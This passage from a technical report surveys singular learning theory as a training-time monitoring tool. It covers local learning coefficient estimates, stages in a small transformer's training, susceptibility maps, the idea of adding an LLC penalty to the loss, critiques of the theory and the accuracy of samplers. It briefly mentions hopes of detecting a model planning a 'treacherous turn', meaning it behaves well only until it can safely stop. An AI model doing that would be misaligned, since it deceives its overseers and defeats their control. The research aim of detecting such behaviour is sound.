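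The order of the estimates may also be easier to get right than their values. Mathematicians know the exact LLC of only a few kinds of network, such as those built from linear layers, and *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026) derives only an upper bound for three-layer networks. So nobody can check an estimate for a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, against a true value. Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024) acknowledge this in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, but they have reason to believe that when one attention head has a higher estimate than another, its true LLC is also higher.

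In The Cognitive Revolution's *Embryology of AI*, the podcast's host, Nathan Labenz, hopes that instruments running during training could catch problems before they seriously affect behaviour, such as one from the training of Claude 4. Anthropic accidentally left out a dataset about harmful system prompts (the instructions that set up a model's role), and the model learned to follow such prompts instead of refusing them. Anthropic found the problem through behavioural tests and patched it. Jesse Hoogland of Timaeus described a more distant goal in an interview with Filan, *Jesse Hoogland on Singular Learning Theory*. Hoogland hoped to detect someday that a model is planning a "treacherous turn", meaning that it behaves well only until it can safely stop. The evidence so far comes mostly from small models learning ordinary skills.

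### Stages in the LLC curve

In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained a two-layer attention-only language model with about 3 million weights for 50,000 steps. They also trained a transformer with about 50,000 weights to infer a linear rule from examples in its input. They saved copies of each model (checkpoints) during training and estimated the LLC at each one. For the language model, each estimate used 20 SGLD chains of 200 steps, and the estimates for all checkpoints took about 200 hours in total on one GPU.

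The theory predicts that the posterior jumps between solutions as data accumulate, and that the LLC stays steady while the posterior remains on one solution. By analogy, Hoogland and colleagues looked for places where the LLC curve levels off during training. They smoothed the curve, computed its slope against the logarithm of the training step, and marked a boundary wherever the slope was close to zero. This divided the language model's training into five stages. They then looked for other measurements that changed in each stage.

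| Stage | Steps | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| LM1 | 0–900 | The model learned which token (a word or piece of a word) tends to follow the current one |
| LM2 | 900–6,500 | It learned common sequences of three or four tokens and began to use their positions |
| LM3 | 6,500–8,500 | Some first-layer heads began to attend to the previous token, while the LLC fell |
| LM4 | 8,500–17,000 | Second-layer heads completed the induction circuit, and predictions made better use of earlier text |
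| LM5 | 17,000–50,000 | The researchers found no significant change |

The language model's loss curve does not clearly show these boundaries. Five runs with different random starts all went through the first four stages, though in three of them the last stage split further. In the regression model, measures of curvature showed only one of the four boundaries that the LLC revealed.

The match is encouraging, but Hoogland and colleagues drew the boundaries first and then searched for changes that coincided with them, so some matches would be likely even if the boundaries meant little. The match at the end of LM1 is harder to explain this way, because at about that step the model's predictions came closest to what one would predict from the current token alone. The boundaries also depend on the smoothing, the spacing of the checkpoints and how small a slope counts as zero. Hoogland and colleagues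 did not establish that changes in the LLC cause changes in the model, and they left that question to future work.

Large models may not show such stages. Murfet told The Cognitive Revolution that nobody really expects hundreds of clear steps in the loss or other measurements of a large model. He said that finding the structure in training that looks smooth would take more finely tuned instruments.

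### Separate heads and kinds of text

The refined LLC is one such instrument. Wang, Hoogland and colleagues estimate the LLC of a single attention head by freezing all the other weights. They can also compute the loss on a different body of text, such as computer code, to measure how tightly that text constrains the head.

The researchers applied this to the same small language model, which has 16 heads. The heads' curves were similar early in training and then diverged. When they grouped the heads by the shape of their curves, the groups matched the types they had identified from the heads' behaviour. In the second layer, heads that had memorised many common word sequences had high values, and heads that followed simple rules, such as matching brackets, had low ones. Hoogland told Filan that other techniques could probably group the heads too.

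Measuring the refined LLC on different kinds of text gave more specific information. At the end of training, the two induction heads had nearly the same value on ordinary text, but one had a much higher value on code. The researchers predicted that this head had specialised in patterns common in code. To test this, they replaced each head's output with its average and checked which predictions worsened most. The head with the higher value mattered more for predicting repeated patterns with punctuation and special characters.

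With the refined LLC, the researchers also found a circuit they had not known about. They measured each head's refined LLC on text generated by a one-layer model, which can predict only fairly simple sequences. During LM3, the values began to fall for the sequence-memorising heads in the first layer, while those in the second layer were still rising. This suggested that the first-layer heads were switching from memorising simple sequences to supporting the second layer. The researchers then disrupted only the connection between the layers and found that one second-layer head had come to rely on this support to close nested brackets.

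### Maps of susceptibilities

In *Embryology of a Language Model*, Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025) followed the same model using susceptibilities. They took 260,000 tokens in context from 13 collections of text and computed 16 susceptibilities for each token, one per head. Each susceptibility is roughly how fast a head's refined LLC changes as the token becomes more common in its context. They then used a program called UMAP to map the tokens at each of four checkpoints, placing tokens with similar susceptibilities close together.

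The map of the finished model is long and thin. Tokens that the heads jointly make more probable lie towards one end and tokens that they jointly make less probable lie towards the other, and this direction accounts for 95 per cent of the variation. As the induction circuit forms, tokens that continue a repeated sequence gather along one side. The researchers also noticed a fin of spaces and line breaks that follow other spaces, with longer runs of spaces towards its edge. They infer that the model has learned to count spaces, but they don't yet know how.

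Such maps are useful for monitoring because they can reveal a structure nobody was looking for. But UMAP distorts distances, so the researchers ignored any feature that disappeared when they changed its settings. Maps from three more runs had a similar overall shape, and all had the fin. In two of the four runs, the fin's tokens first broke away from the main body, but in the other two they did not, so the same structure can form in different ways.

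### Which signals come early enough

A developer who wants to prevent a change needs a signal that comes before it. A signal that comes with the change can still prompt the developer to return to an earlier checkpoint, but one that comes afterwards mainly helps explain what happened. The induction circuit allows a comparison of timing, because all three studies tracked it in the same model. The model's use of earlier text improved mostly between steps 8,500 and 17,000.

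| Signal | When it changed | Timing relative to the improvement |
|---|---|---|
| LLC of the whole model | Levelled off at about 8,500 and 17,000 | At its start and end |
| Refined LLC of the two induction heads together, on code | Peaked as the improvement ended | At its end |
| Average susceptibility of repeated sequences | Rose slowly from about 2,000 and rapidly by 10,000 | Began before |
| Separation of repeated sequences on the map | Absent at 9,000, obvious at 17,500 | During |
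| K-composition | Rose gradually from about 2,000 and faster from about 8,500 | Began before |

K-composition, the last signal in the table, measures how much a later head uses an earlier head's output to determine where it attends. It began to rise about as early as the susceptibilities did, and researchers can compute it directly from the weights without any sampling. The susceptibilities therefore gave no clear lead over a measurement that takes less computation. Both measurements also required some knowledge of what to look for, since susceptibilities need a list of text patterns to average over and K-composition needs a pair of heads to compare.

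More basically, a plateau in the LLC is a poor warning because nobody can recognise it until the curve has flattened, and Wang, Hoogland and colleagues interpret it as the point where some structure or behaviour finishes developing. The original study's smoothing also used later checkpoints to place earlier boundaries, which would not be possible during a run. The boundaries are uncertain too. For some texts, stage LM3 appeared to run from 5,500 to 8,000 steps instead of 6,500 to 8,500, which Wang, Hoogland and colleagues attribute mostly to a change in their sampler settings.

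A change in the LLC's direction might be more useful. In the language model, the LLC began to fall around step 6,500, about 2,000 steps before the main improvement. In the regression model, it fell between about steps 40,000 and 320,000, while the model got better on typical inputs but worse on unusually large ones. A developer who saw the LLC falling would therefore have reason to look more closely, but couldn't tell from the fall alone whether to intervene.

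The circuit for nested brackets is a more promising case. The refined LLC of the supporting first-layer heads began to fall during LM3, and their K-composition with the second layer began to rise only in LM4. The refined LLC therefore seems to have changed before another sign of the same structure, though it is less clear whether it changed before the model's behaviour did. The researchers made this comparison after training had finished. None of the three studies set a warning criterion in advance and tested on new runs how often it gave timely warnings or false alarms.

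Wang and Murfet suggest intervening during short critical periods, which requires knowing when a network is easy to influence but not necessarily predicting a particular behaviour. Wang, Hoogland and colleagues point to earlier experiments on image networks, in which interventions did the most lasting damage while the amount of information in the weights was rising. The attention heads in their language model go through a similar rise and fall in refined LLC. The rise would be a natural time to intervene, though they did not test whether the heads are easier to influence then.

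### Comparing training settings

Researchers can also use the LLC to compare finished networks. Lau and colleagues trained ResNet18, a standard image classifier, on CIFAR10, a collection of small images. They varied the learning rate (which sets the size of each training step), the batch size (the number of examples used in each step) and the momentum (how much of the previous step carries into the next). Higher learning rates, smaller batches and higher momentum all lowered the estimated LLC and raised accuracy on new images. The training loss fell to nearly zero in most runs, so it could not have distinguished the settings.

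Accuracy on held-out images separated them, and it is much easier to measure. The LLC would be more valuable where developers have no suitable test data, for instance because they can't reproduce the situations a model will face after release. But the LLC's agreement with accuracy on ordinary test images doesn't show that it would be reliable in such cases.

The LLC might also be used to compare how much models have memorised. Hoogland told Filan that in several small experiments, including the one on attention heads, the LLC rises with the amount a model has memorised. In a review of its work in 2024, Timaeus described a project with the UK AI Security Institute to investigate whether the LLC could distinguish models that pass a test by rote from models that have learned something general. This depends on the LLC responding to memorisation in large models as it does in small ones.

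### Choosing between checkpoints

When two checkpoints have the same training loss, Watanabe's theory suggests preferring the one with the lower LLC, although these studies did not test the LLC as a way to choose a checkpoint. In the theory, a Bayesian predictor trained on n examples has an expected excess loss of about λ/n on new data from the same source, where λ is the learning coefficient. With 10,000 examples, an LLC of 10 gives an excess loss of about 0.0010, and an LLC of 12 gives about 0.0012.

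Timaeus describes an experiment in which preferring a lower local learning coefficient (LLC) would have helped a developer who wanted a general solution. Transformers learned to infer linear rules from examples, and the training data used a fixed set of rules. When the set was of intermediate size, the networks first found a general method that also works for other rules, then replaced it with one specialised to the rules in the set. The specialised method is more accurate on the training distribution but more complex, so selecting by loss would favour it. Giving enough weight to the LLC would favour the general method instead.

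The regression model of Hoogland and colleagues is a counterexample. At step 320,000 it had a lower LLC than at step 40,000 and did better on typical inputs, so the later checkpoint is better by both criteria, even though it handles unusually large inputs worse. Hoogland and colleagues partly explain the fall in the LLC. Many of the weights that scale the network's internal signals had shrunk to zero, so many other weights could vary without affecting its output. This lowers the LLC whether or not the network has lost something useful.

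A low LLC does not show that a model is safe, because a loosely constrained solution may still be unwanted, and because the LLC gives no information about inputs missing from the data used to measure it.

### Adding the LLC to the loss

The most direct way to act on the LLC would be to penalise it during training. If w₀ is the network's current weights, training would minimise

Lₙ(w₀) + c × estimated λ(w₀),

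where c sets the strength of the penalty. As of December 2026, no published work appears to have tried this, although penalties on the sharpness of the loss or the size of its gradient are common.

Training needs the gradient of the penalty, meaning how the estimate changes as each weight changes. In the estimator, w₀ appears directly in the subtracted loss, and it is also the centre of the pull that keeps the samples nearby. Moving the centre makes some variations more probable and others less, and the covariance identity behind susceptibilities gives the effect on the average. The gradient is

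nβ × [γ·Cov(w, Lₙ(w)) − ∇Lₙ(w₀)],

where ∇Lₙ(w₀) is the ordinary gradient of the training loss. The covariance has one entry for every weight in the network and describes how that weight varies with the loss across the samples.

Every training step changes the weights on which the posterior is centred, so each evaluation requires a new sampling run. Hoogland and colleagues used 4,000 draws per checkpoint, and each draw takes about as much compute as a training step, so computing a penalty at every step with the same settings would make training take about 4,000 times as much compute. Timaeus reports that a few hundred draws are often enough for consistent measurements even in large models, but that would still multiply the compute by a few hundred. Updating the penalty every 100 steps would reduce the extra compute to a few times that of ordinary training, but training would use an outdated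 penalty gradient between updates.

The gradient would also be noisy. With 400 independent draws, the estimated correlation between a weight and the loss has a standard error of about 0.05. If 3 million weights vary independently, their typical correlation with the loss can be at most about 0.0006, because the squares of the correlations add up to no more than 1. Each estimate would therefore be mostly noise, though some of that noise would average out over many training steps.

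Even with unlimited computing power, the penalty has a flaw, because training can lower the estimate by raising the network's loss, which is subtracted. For a single weight with loss w², nβ = 1,000 and γ = 1, the estimate at the minimum, w₀ = 0, is correct at 0.50. At w₀ = 0.02 the loss is only 0.0004 higher, but the estimate drops to 0.10, and at w₀ = 0.03 it is −0.40. With c = 0.01, moving from 0 to 0.02 reduces the penalty by 0.004, ten times the increase in the loss. Training would therefore push the weight away from the minimum, even though the LLC there has not changed.

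When the penalty strength c equals 1/(nβ), the two copies of Lₙ(w₀) cancel, and training minimises the average loss over the local posterior. When c is larger, the formula directly rewards a higher loss at the current weights. A practical penalty would have to keep c below 1/(nβ) or use an estimate that works away from a minimum.

A penalty that worked perfectly could still favour the wrong solution. In the free-energy example with LLCs of 10 and 12, the solution with the lower LLC remained favoured until its loss was 0.00184 per example higher than the other's. If that solution is an unwanted shortcut, a penalty with c = 0.0005 raises that threshold to 0.00284 and makes the shortcut harder to displace. Wang and Murfet could avoid this problem in the bracket task only because they had already identified both rules.

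## The objection that Bayesian theory does not describe gradient training

The LLC and susceptibilities both describe the posterior, but developers don't train large networks by sampling from it. They use stochastic gradient descent (SGD) or a variant, which starts from one random setting of the weights and repeatedly takes a small step to lower the loss on a batch of examples. Each run follows a single path through weight space, and it may end at a solution with low posterior probability because no downhill route led from its starting point to a more probable one.

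An example with one weight shows how far the Bayesian posterior and gradient training can differ. Suppose the loss has two equally low minima. It rises as the square of the distance from the first and as the fourth power of the distance from the second, so the LLCs are 1/2 and 1/4. With 10,000 examples, the posterior probability near the second minimum is about 10 times that near the first, and with a million examples it is about 32 times. Plain gradient descent ends at whichever minimum is on the same side of the ridge as its starting point. If half the starting points are on each side, half the runs end at each minimum, however much data there is. Noise from random batches can carry a run across the ridge, but it won't necessarily divide the runs between the minima in the proportions the posterior implies.

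The theory's supporters acknowledge the gap between Bayesian theory and gradient training. Murfet said on the AXRP podcast that inferring stages in a training run from jumps in the posterior is not rigorously justified. Wang and Murfet treat the match between SGD and the posterior as a hypothesis and count the success of their own interventions as evidence for it.

### Whether a low LLC means a simple function

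Joar Skalse's LessWrong post *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* (2023) criticizes the theory for a different reason. Skalse sets aside the gradient-descent objection, arguing that SGD behaves much like Bayesian sampling in experiments. The main complaint is that which function the network has learned, and whether that function will be right on new inputs, cannot be determined from a solution's LLC. Both depend on how the architecture turns weights into functions, which Skalse calls the parameter-function map.

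Skalse's example is a model with 15 weights:

f(x) = θ₁x⁴ + θ₂θ₃x³ + θ₄θ₅θ₆x² + θ₇θ₈θ₉θ₁₀x + θ₁₁θ₁₂θ₁₃θ₁₄θ₁₅.

The training data consist of one point, x = 1 and y = 1. Both f(x) = 1 and f(x) = x⁴ fit it. The constant is the more natural guess, but Skalse argues that x⁴ has the lower LLC, because more of the weights can vary without changing the function. The model would therefore learn the worse guess, even though it meets the theory's assumptions.

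The details of the example are wrong. With one data point, the loss depends only on the sum of the five coefficients, and the LLC is 1/2 at every perfect fit. With enough data to determine the whole function, each coefficient contributes 1/2, because the square of a product of weights has the same LLC as the square of a single weight. The total is therefore 5/2 for both x⁴ and the constant. The functions differ only in their multiplicity, which is the smaller correction to the volume law and does favour x⁴. Skalse's general point still holds, though. In the model that Lau and colleagues built to mix copying with a random lookup table, the table has a much lower LLC than copying.

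Murfet replied in the comments that the LLC measures how difficult it is to refine a nearly correct setting of the weights in a particular model, and was never meant to measure a function's simplicity in the abstract. Murfet also separated two questions: how a model with more weights than examples can generalise at all, and why neural networks in particular generalise well on natural data. Murfet thinks the theory comes close to answering the first but is far from answering the second. Skalse agreed that this was exactly the criticism, and Murfet conceded that some introductory posts could lead readers to think the theory had settled the second question.

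Hoogland thought the polynomial was unrepresentative of neural networks, where simpler functions tend to leave the weights more freedom. For instance, a ReLU network with one input draws a curve out of straight pieces. If two neighbouring pieces line up, the joint between them no longer affects the curve, so it can slide along the line as far as the next joint. A simpler curve has more such joints. Skalse agreed that this is probably true of neural networks, and that a low LLC almost certainly goes with simplicity in them, but replied that this is a fact about their parameter-function map that the theory's theorems don't prove.

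Another commenter, Patrick Forré of the University of Amsterdam, pointed out that the LLC already depends on the parameter-function map. But the theory gives no general way to predict, without measuring, which functions will have low LLCs. This matters less in the bracket task, where Wang and Murfet already knew each network's rule, than in choosing between checkpoints, where a developer has to assume that a lower LLC means a better function.

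### Whether the large-data formulas apply

The free-energy formula becomes exact only as the number of examples grows without limit. Skalse considers this the less interesting case, because classical learning theory already explains why a well-behaved model generalises with unlimited data. The puzzle is why networks generalise so well from relatively little data.

Skalse also doubts that the most singular points, where several valleys of low loss meet, dominate the posterior in practice. In the toy network that multiplies its input by a and then by b, the loss is proportional to a²b² and the correct settings form a cross. If both weights range from −1 to 1, the central square from −0.1 to 0.1 contains 10 per cent of the cross's length. It contains 42 per cent of the settings with a²b² below one millionth, which is roughly the tolerance that a million examples impose. The share reaches 69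 per cent only when the tolerance falls to one trillionth. Skalse's own example replaces the loss with the smaller of |a| and |b|, which has sharp creases. The correct settings are the same, but the central share stays at about 10 per cent however much data there is. ReLU networks also have creases in their loss, although smooth functions can approximate them.

In *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning, but not the thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*, Dmitry Vaintrob raises a related worry that in a network with very many weights, the formula's error at a realistic amount of data could be enormous, perhaps exponential in the number of weights. Murfet replied to Skalse that only experiments can settle whether the formula is useful at realistic sizes. It had worked better than expected in a toy model, and Murfet considered the question open for large language models. Murfet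 told AXRP that even in the toy model, a constant term that the simplified formula omits was not negligible at the sample sizes used.

The large-data objection applies more to the LLC than to susceptibilities. Internal model selection and the interpretation of the LLC as an exponent both depend on the large-data limit, but the covariance formula for susceptibilities is exact for the posterior at any amount of data. The harder question for susceptibilities is whether training responds the way the posterior does.

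### How often SGD and sampling agree

Skalse's evidence comes from *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020), by Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues, including Skalse. For each task, they typically trained between 10,000 and a million networks from different random starts, and normally stopped each one as soon as it classified every training example correctly. They treated two networks as having learned the same function if both gave the same labels to a set of test examples, and counted how often SGD found each function. They then estimated the posterior probability of the same functions with a Gaussian process, an approximation that is exact for infinitely wide networks.

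The two sets of probabilities were closely correlated across several architectures, optimisers and datasets, including images and film reviews. This is impressive because the posterior probabilities of functions that fit the training data perfectly can differ by hundreds of orders of magnitude. SGD mostly found the few functions with high posterior probability, which were simple and made few errors. The smaller differences that remained depended on the optimiser and batch size.

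This result gives the Bayesian picture broader support than any other discussed here, but it comes from wide networks on two-class problems. The comparison did not involve LLCs or local posteriors. It defined functions by their labels on ordinary test examples, so it leaves open how well SGD and the Bayesian posterior agree on inputs unlike the training data. The comparison also spans hundreds of orders of magnitude, and differences that look small on that scale could determine which of two common solutions SGD finds.

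Theorists have had more success with SGD's behaviour near a single solution. In *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent*, Smith and Le (2017) observe that SGD would act like a posterior sampler if its batch noise were the same everywhere and equally strong in all directions, but in real networks it is generally neither. In *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference*, Mandt, Hoffman and Blei (2017) analyse SGD with a constant step size, which first approaches a minimum and then bounces around it. With suitable settings, the distribution of the points it visits there approximates the posterior. Their analysis treats the loss near the minimum as quadratic, which is wrong for singular models.

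In *Almost Bayesian*, Hennick and De Baerdemacker (2025) try to remove that restriction. They model late training as diffusion through a porous material, in which the LLC describes the shape of the pores. Moving ten times as far takes 100 times as long in ordinary diffusion, but they found that it took roughly 1,000 times as long in a language model with about a million weights. They attribute the slowdown to the LLC and a second quantity, the spectral dimension, which describes how fast training spreads through the weights it can reach. But they calculated the spectral dimension from the same distance measurements, so the good fit confirms that diffusion is slow but not that the LLC helps explain why.

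They also derive the distribution that SGD should settle into near a solution, a tempered posterior that stretches or compresses differences in probability according to how easily SGD can move. To test this, they trained many identical small networks to separate two crescents of points, grouped the resulting weights into clusters, and compared each cluster's share under SGD with its share under SGLD. SGD favoured one cluster more than SGLD did. After tempering, the shares almost coincided, with a Kullback–Leibler divergence of 0.009, where zero would mean identical distributions. The tempering depends on a length scale that they chose by comparing the theory with the observed distribution, so the agreement is partly a result of fitting. The theory also assumes large batches and a distribution that has settled down, and it does not cover adaptive optimisers such as Adam, which developers commonly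 use to train language models.

### Transitions in a toy model

*Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (Chen, Lau and colleagues, 2023) compares the two kinds of learning in a network small enough to analyse exactly. The network's task is to compress six features into two numbers and then reconstruct them. Each feature corresponds to an arrow in the plane, and in many solutions the arrows point to the corners of a regular polygon. A hexagon represents all six features, while a pentagon leaves one out.

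| Solution | LLC | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Pentagon | 7 | 0.0687 |
| Pentagon with a positive bias for the ignored feature | 8.5 | 0.0618 |
| Hexagon | 8.5 | 0.0482 |

Going from the standard pentagon to the hexagon fixes three more weights, which adds 3/2 to the LLC. The free-energy formula therefore favours the pentagon when data are scarce and the hexagon when they are plentiful. It never favours the modified pentagon over the hexagon, because the hexagon has the same LLC and a lower loss. Chen and colleagues sampled the posterior with different amounts of data and confirmed the main transition the theory predicted.

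They then trained the network with SGD. The loss fell in steps, and the estimated LLC jumped up at each step. They proposed that a posterior transition lies behind every such transition in training, which they call the Bayesian antecedent hypothesis. The same polygons appear in both processes, and both move from crude solutions to accurate, more constrained ones. But the posterior changed because the researchers added data, whereas the network changed because training continued. A network that represents more features may also simply need more precise weights, in which case loss and LLC would move in opposite directions whether or not SGD resembles sampling.

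### What grokking adds

In grokking, a network first memorises its training examples and then, much later, abruptly starts to get new examples right. The usual task is addition modulo a prime number p, like adding hours on a clock with p hours. The memorising solution and the later, generalising one both fit the training data almost perfectly, and the data stay the same throughout training.

SGD can spend a long time at the memorising solution even when the posterior favours the general one, which is hard to explain if SGD is equivalent to sampling from the posterior. With a fixed dataset the posterior is also fixed, so if it favours the general solution, it does so from the first step. In the comments on Skalse's post, Vaintrob argued that the difference between SGD and sampling matters more than many people realise, because networks that could learn modular addition sometimes memorise instead.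 Skalse answered that the memorising solution has some posterior probability, so it should appear occasionally, and asked whether its frequency was far from the prediction.

In *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026) use the theory only to rank the two solutions, and attribute the timing of the switch to the dynamics of SGD. They studied networks with K hidden neurons that square their inputs, and derived an LLC of K(3p − 1)/2 for the general solution. The LLC estimates at the end of training increased linearly with both p and K, as predicted. In 100 runs with p = 53 and K = 1,024, the estimated LLC rose to a peak and then fell as accuracy on new examples climbed. They computed this estimate from the training data alone, so it gave information about generalisation that the training accuracy did not.

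The formulas are weaker evidence that the posterior favours the general solution. With p = 53 and K = 1,024, they give an LLC of 80,896 for the general solution and at most 27,136 for the memorising one, the opposite of the expected order. The two values aren't comparable, because the memorising formula is for a network whose first layer of weights is fixed. Cullen and colleagues also note that the general solution's LLC would be lower if it used fewer distinct neurons. The claim that grokking leads to a lower LLC therefore rests on the measured curves. Cullen and colleagues, too, describe the theoretical link between the posterior and SGD as open.

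Lakkapragada (2025), in *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions*, tried to predict when transitions occur. Borrowing from the chemistry of reaction rates, Lakkapragada hypothesised that the logarithm of the time to grok varies linearly with the change in free energy. Of 500 networks trained on addition modulo 53, 168 grokked. Among these, the slope had the predicted sign, but the change in free energy explained little of the variation in timing. A second test, on 60 toy models of superposition, gave a slope of the opposite sign. That sign flipped when the transitions were detected differently, and Lakkapragada judged the test inconclusive. In chemistry, the difference in free energy between two states determines which is favoured, but the reaction rate depends on the height of the barrier between them. Lakkapragada measured only the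 difference and left the barrier to future work.

### Global preference and local response

Steering might require training to favour the same solutions as the posterior, even when they lie far apart in weight space (global preference). Or it might require only that a small change in the data moves training around one solution in the same direction as it moves the local posterior (local response). Murfet drew a similar distinction on AXRP. Which of two distant solutions SGD reaches depends on its whole trajectory, which is hard to relate to the posterior. But when two similar next steps are available, one simpler and the other more accurate, the theory gives a prediction that researchers can test.

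The bracket experiment depends on global preference, because it uses the relative LLCs of nesting and counting to influence which rule a new network learns. Even on the original data, different random starts had produced both rules, which would be surprising if each run were a draw from the posterior. With equal losses and 10,000 examples, an LLC difference of only about 0.12 gives a three-to-one split, and a difference of 2 would make the less favoured rule extremely rare. SGD probably follows the posterior's preference only loosely. Patterning can still work if lowering a rule's LLC relative to the other's makes training find that rule more often, and the retrained networks did shift in the intended direction.

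The experiment on the induction circuit relies on local response instead, because Wang and Murfet chose the weights from responses measured in one finished model, without ranking solutions by LLC. Since they retrained from scratch, those responses had to remain informative while the circuit was still forming. The result could also be explained without the posterior, because a circuit that continues repeated sequences reduces the loss less when the training data contains fewer of them. The reward-model experiments also rely on local response.

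Adjusting the data during training would depend most directly on local response. For this to work, SGD would have to respond to changes in the data as the local posterior does, even at weights that are not yet at a minimum. Hennick and De Baerdemacker's theory covers only late training.

Monitoring does not depend on either claim. As Murfet pointed out on the AXRP podcast, the local learning coefficient (LLC) describes how the loss changes as the weights vary, even if SGD samples poorly from the Bayesian posterior.

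## Whether the estimates are accurate enough to act on

Even if the posterior is the right thing to study, researchers can only estimate LLCs and susceptibilities from a finite training set and a limited number of approximate samples from it. The resulting errors matter most for patterning, which requires inverting the susceptibility matrix.

### How the sampler's settings change the answer

The effect of SGLD's step size and running time is easy to calculate for the earlier predictor with two weights, when the second weight matters for only one example in 1,000. Its exact LLC is 1. With nβ = 1,000 and γ = 1, perfect sampling from the local posterior gives 0.83, because the data constrain the second weight only about twice as strongly as the pull towards w₀ does. SGLD gives the following values on average, even if every step uses the whole training set:

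| Step size | Estimate after 200 steps | Estimate after 50,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 0.50 | 0.76 |
| 0.0001 | 0.55 | 0.86 |
| 0.001 | 1.15 | 1.33 |

With the smallest steps, the second weight has hardly moved after 200 steps, so the estimate misses its contribution. With the largest steps, the first weight keeps overshooting the bottom of its valley, which doubles its contribution from 0.5 to 1.0. At a step size of 0.003, the overshoot grows with every step and the chain diverges. The estimate of 1.15 is about as close to the true LLC as 0.86 is, but only because the errors from the overshoot and the short run partly cancel.

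The LLC estimate depends on the strength of localisation, γ, even with perfect sampling. In the same example, raising γ from 1 to 100 lowers the estimate from 0.83 to 0.49, and lowering γ to 0.01 raises it to 1.00. Weaker localisation is not always better, because the chain needs longer to explore the flat directions and may move to a different solution. If that solution has a lower loss than w₀, the estimate can be negative.

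Sampling at a finite temperature causes a separate error. According to Elliott and Murfet, the gap between the finite-temperature value and the LLC can shrink as slowly as 1/log(nβ). A toy network that multiplies its input by a and then by b, with loss a²b², has an LLC of 1/2. With a uniform prior from −1 to 1 on both weights and β = 1/log n, even perfect sampling gives 0.39 for 10,000 examples and only 0.42 for a million.

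The choice of β also affects susceptibilities. *Thermodynamic Response Functions in Singular Bayesian Models* (2026) follows three small models as β changes. Its susceptibilities measure how much a structural property, such as the number of active hidden units, fluctuates, not how it responds to data. They peak where the posterior is moving from one structure to another. In the neural network, this happens when solutions with different numbers of active units coexist. A large susceptibility may therefore mean that the chosen β is close to such a transition.

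Random error matters too, because the estimator subtracts two similar losses and multiplies the difference by nβ. Suppose the measured loss has a standard deviation of 0.05 across draws because each draw uses a different small batch. Averaging 400 independent draws leaves a standard error of 0.0025. With 10,000 examples, nβ is 1,086, so the standard error of the estimated LLC is 2.7, which is larger than the gap between the solutions with LLCs of 10 and 12 in the earlier example. Successive draws from one chain are correlated, which makes the error larger. Running more chains reduces the random error, but chains with the same step size and γ share the same bias.

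Small batches also add noise to the gradients, and so to the chain's movements. With smaller steps or larger batches, this noise shrinks relative to the noise SGLD adds by design, but smaller steps require longer chains.

Researchers make these trade-offs differently. For their small language model, Hoogland and colleagues ran 20 chains of 200 steps at each checkpoint. For linear networks, *From Global to Local* used a single chain of 50,000 steps, discarded the first 45,000, and set γ to 1 and the batch size to 500. It used a million examples, so nβ was about 72,000, and took the starting loss from a single batch. An error of 0.0001 in that loss would shift the estimate by about 7. That shift is negligible for a network whose LLC is in the hundreds of thousands, but not for one whose LLC is 10. Two published LLCs are therefore comparable only if the settings match or the researchers have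 checked that the settings make little difference.

Preconditioning gives each weight its own step size, larger in flat directions and smaller in steep ones. *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* (Furman and Lau, 2024) tested this by rescaling the layers of small ReLU networks, which leaves the true LLC unchanged. The estimates stayed the same, up to statistical error, as the scale factor varied over eight orders of magnitude. But Furman and Lau knew the scale factor and set the step sizes by hand to compensate. In a real network, the sampler has to estimate suitable step sizes as it runs.

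### Checks against known answers

Furman and Lau first compared SGLD with an older sampler that uses the whole training set at every step and rejects some moves to correct for the step size. They used a ReLU network with two hidden layers of 20 neurons, and between 100 and 100,000 training examples. The two samplers gave nearly identical estimates, and SGLD was much faster on the larger datasets. The test favoured small batches. The network itself had generated the correct answers without noise, so every example's gradient was zero at the starting weights and the choice of batch made no difference there.

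Two samplers can agree and both be wrong, so researchers also test LLC estimates on deep linear networks, which multiply their input by one matrix after another. Such a network can only compute what a single matrix could, but it is singular because many sets of matrices have the same product. A formula by the mathematician Miki Aoyagi gives the lowest LLC of any perfect solution, and researchers compare the estimates with this value. In networks of up to 100 million weights, Furman and Lau found that SGLD estimates closely followed the formula, including when sampling started from weights found by SGD. But they measured randomly chosen solutions, whose true LLCs could be higher than the formula's value, so close agreement did not prove that the estimates were exact.

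The benchmark in *From Global to Local* removes this ambiguity by constructing solutions whose LLCs are known exactly. Some are the most singular solutions possible, in networks of up to 100 million weights. Others are more typical, but only in networks of up to about 10,000 weights, because calculating their exact LLCs becomes infeasible in larger networks. The benchmark compares five samplers. Each has some step size at which its average error is close to zero, but many of plain SGLD's runs at that step size fail numerically. The best two samplers adjust the step size for each weight, using rules from the optimisers RMSProp and Adam. They are accurate over a wider range of step sizes and more often rank two networks correctly. Their advantage is clear at 10 million weights, smaller at 100 million and uncertain at 100,000.

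Accuracy also depends on the type of solution. In the smaller networks, plain SGLD estimated the LLC accurately for typical solutions but consistently underestimated it for the most singular ones. The two adaptive samplers overestimated the LLCs of typical solutions, for reasons the researchers could not explain. For a given network and task, the most singular solutions have the lowest LLCs, so both errors exaggerate the difference between the two types. A developer could still rank the two types correctly but would overestimate how much the LLC changed when training moved from one to the other.

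The RMSProp version's failures are easier to handle than the Adam version's because they are more obvious. If the step size is too large, the RMSProp version produces sudden spikes in the loss and estimates far above half the number of weights, the upper limit for any LLC. The Adam version deteriorates gradually, without a clear warning. The researchers also estimated the LLCs of attention heads in a four-layer language model throughout its training. The RMSProp version gave consistent curves, but SGLD did not and sometimes returned plausible but inaccurate values. The true LLCs of these heads are unknown, so this part of the study could test only whether the estimates were stable.

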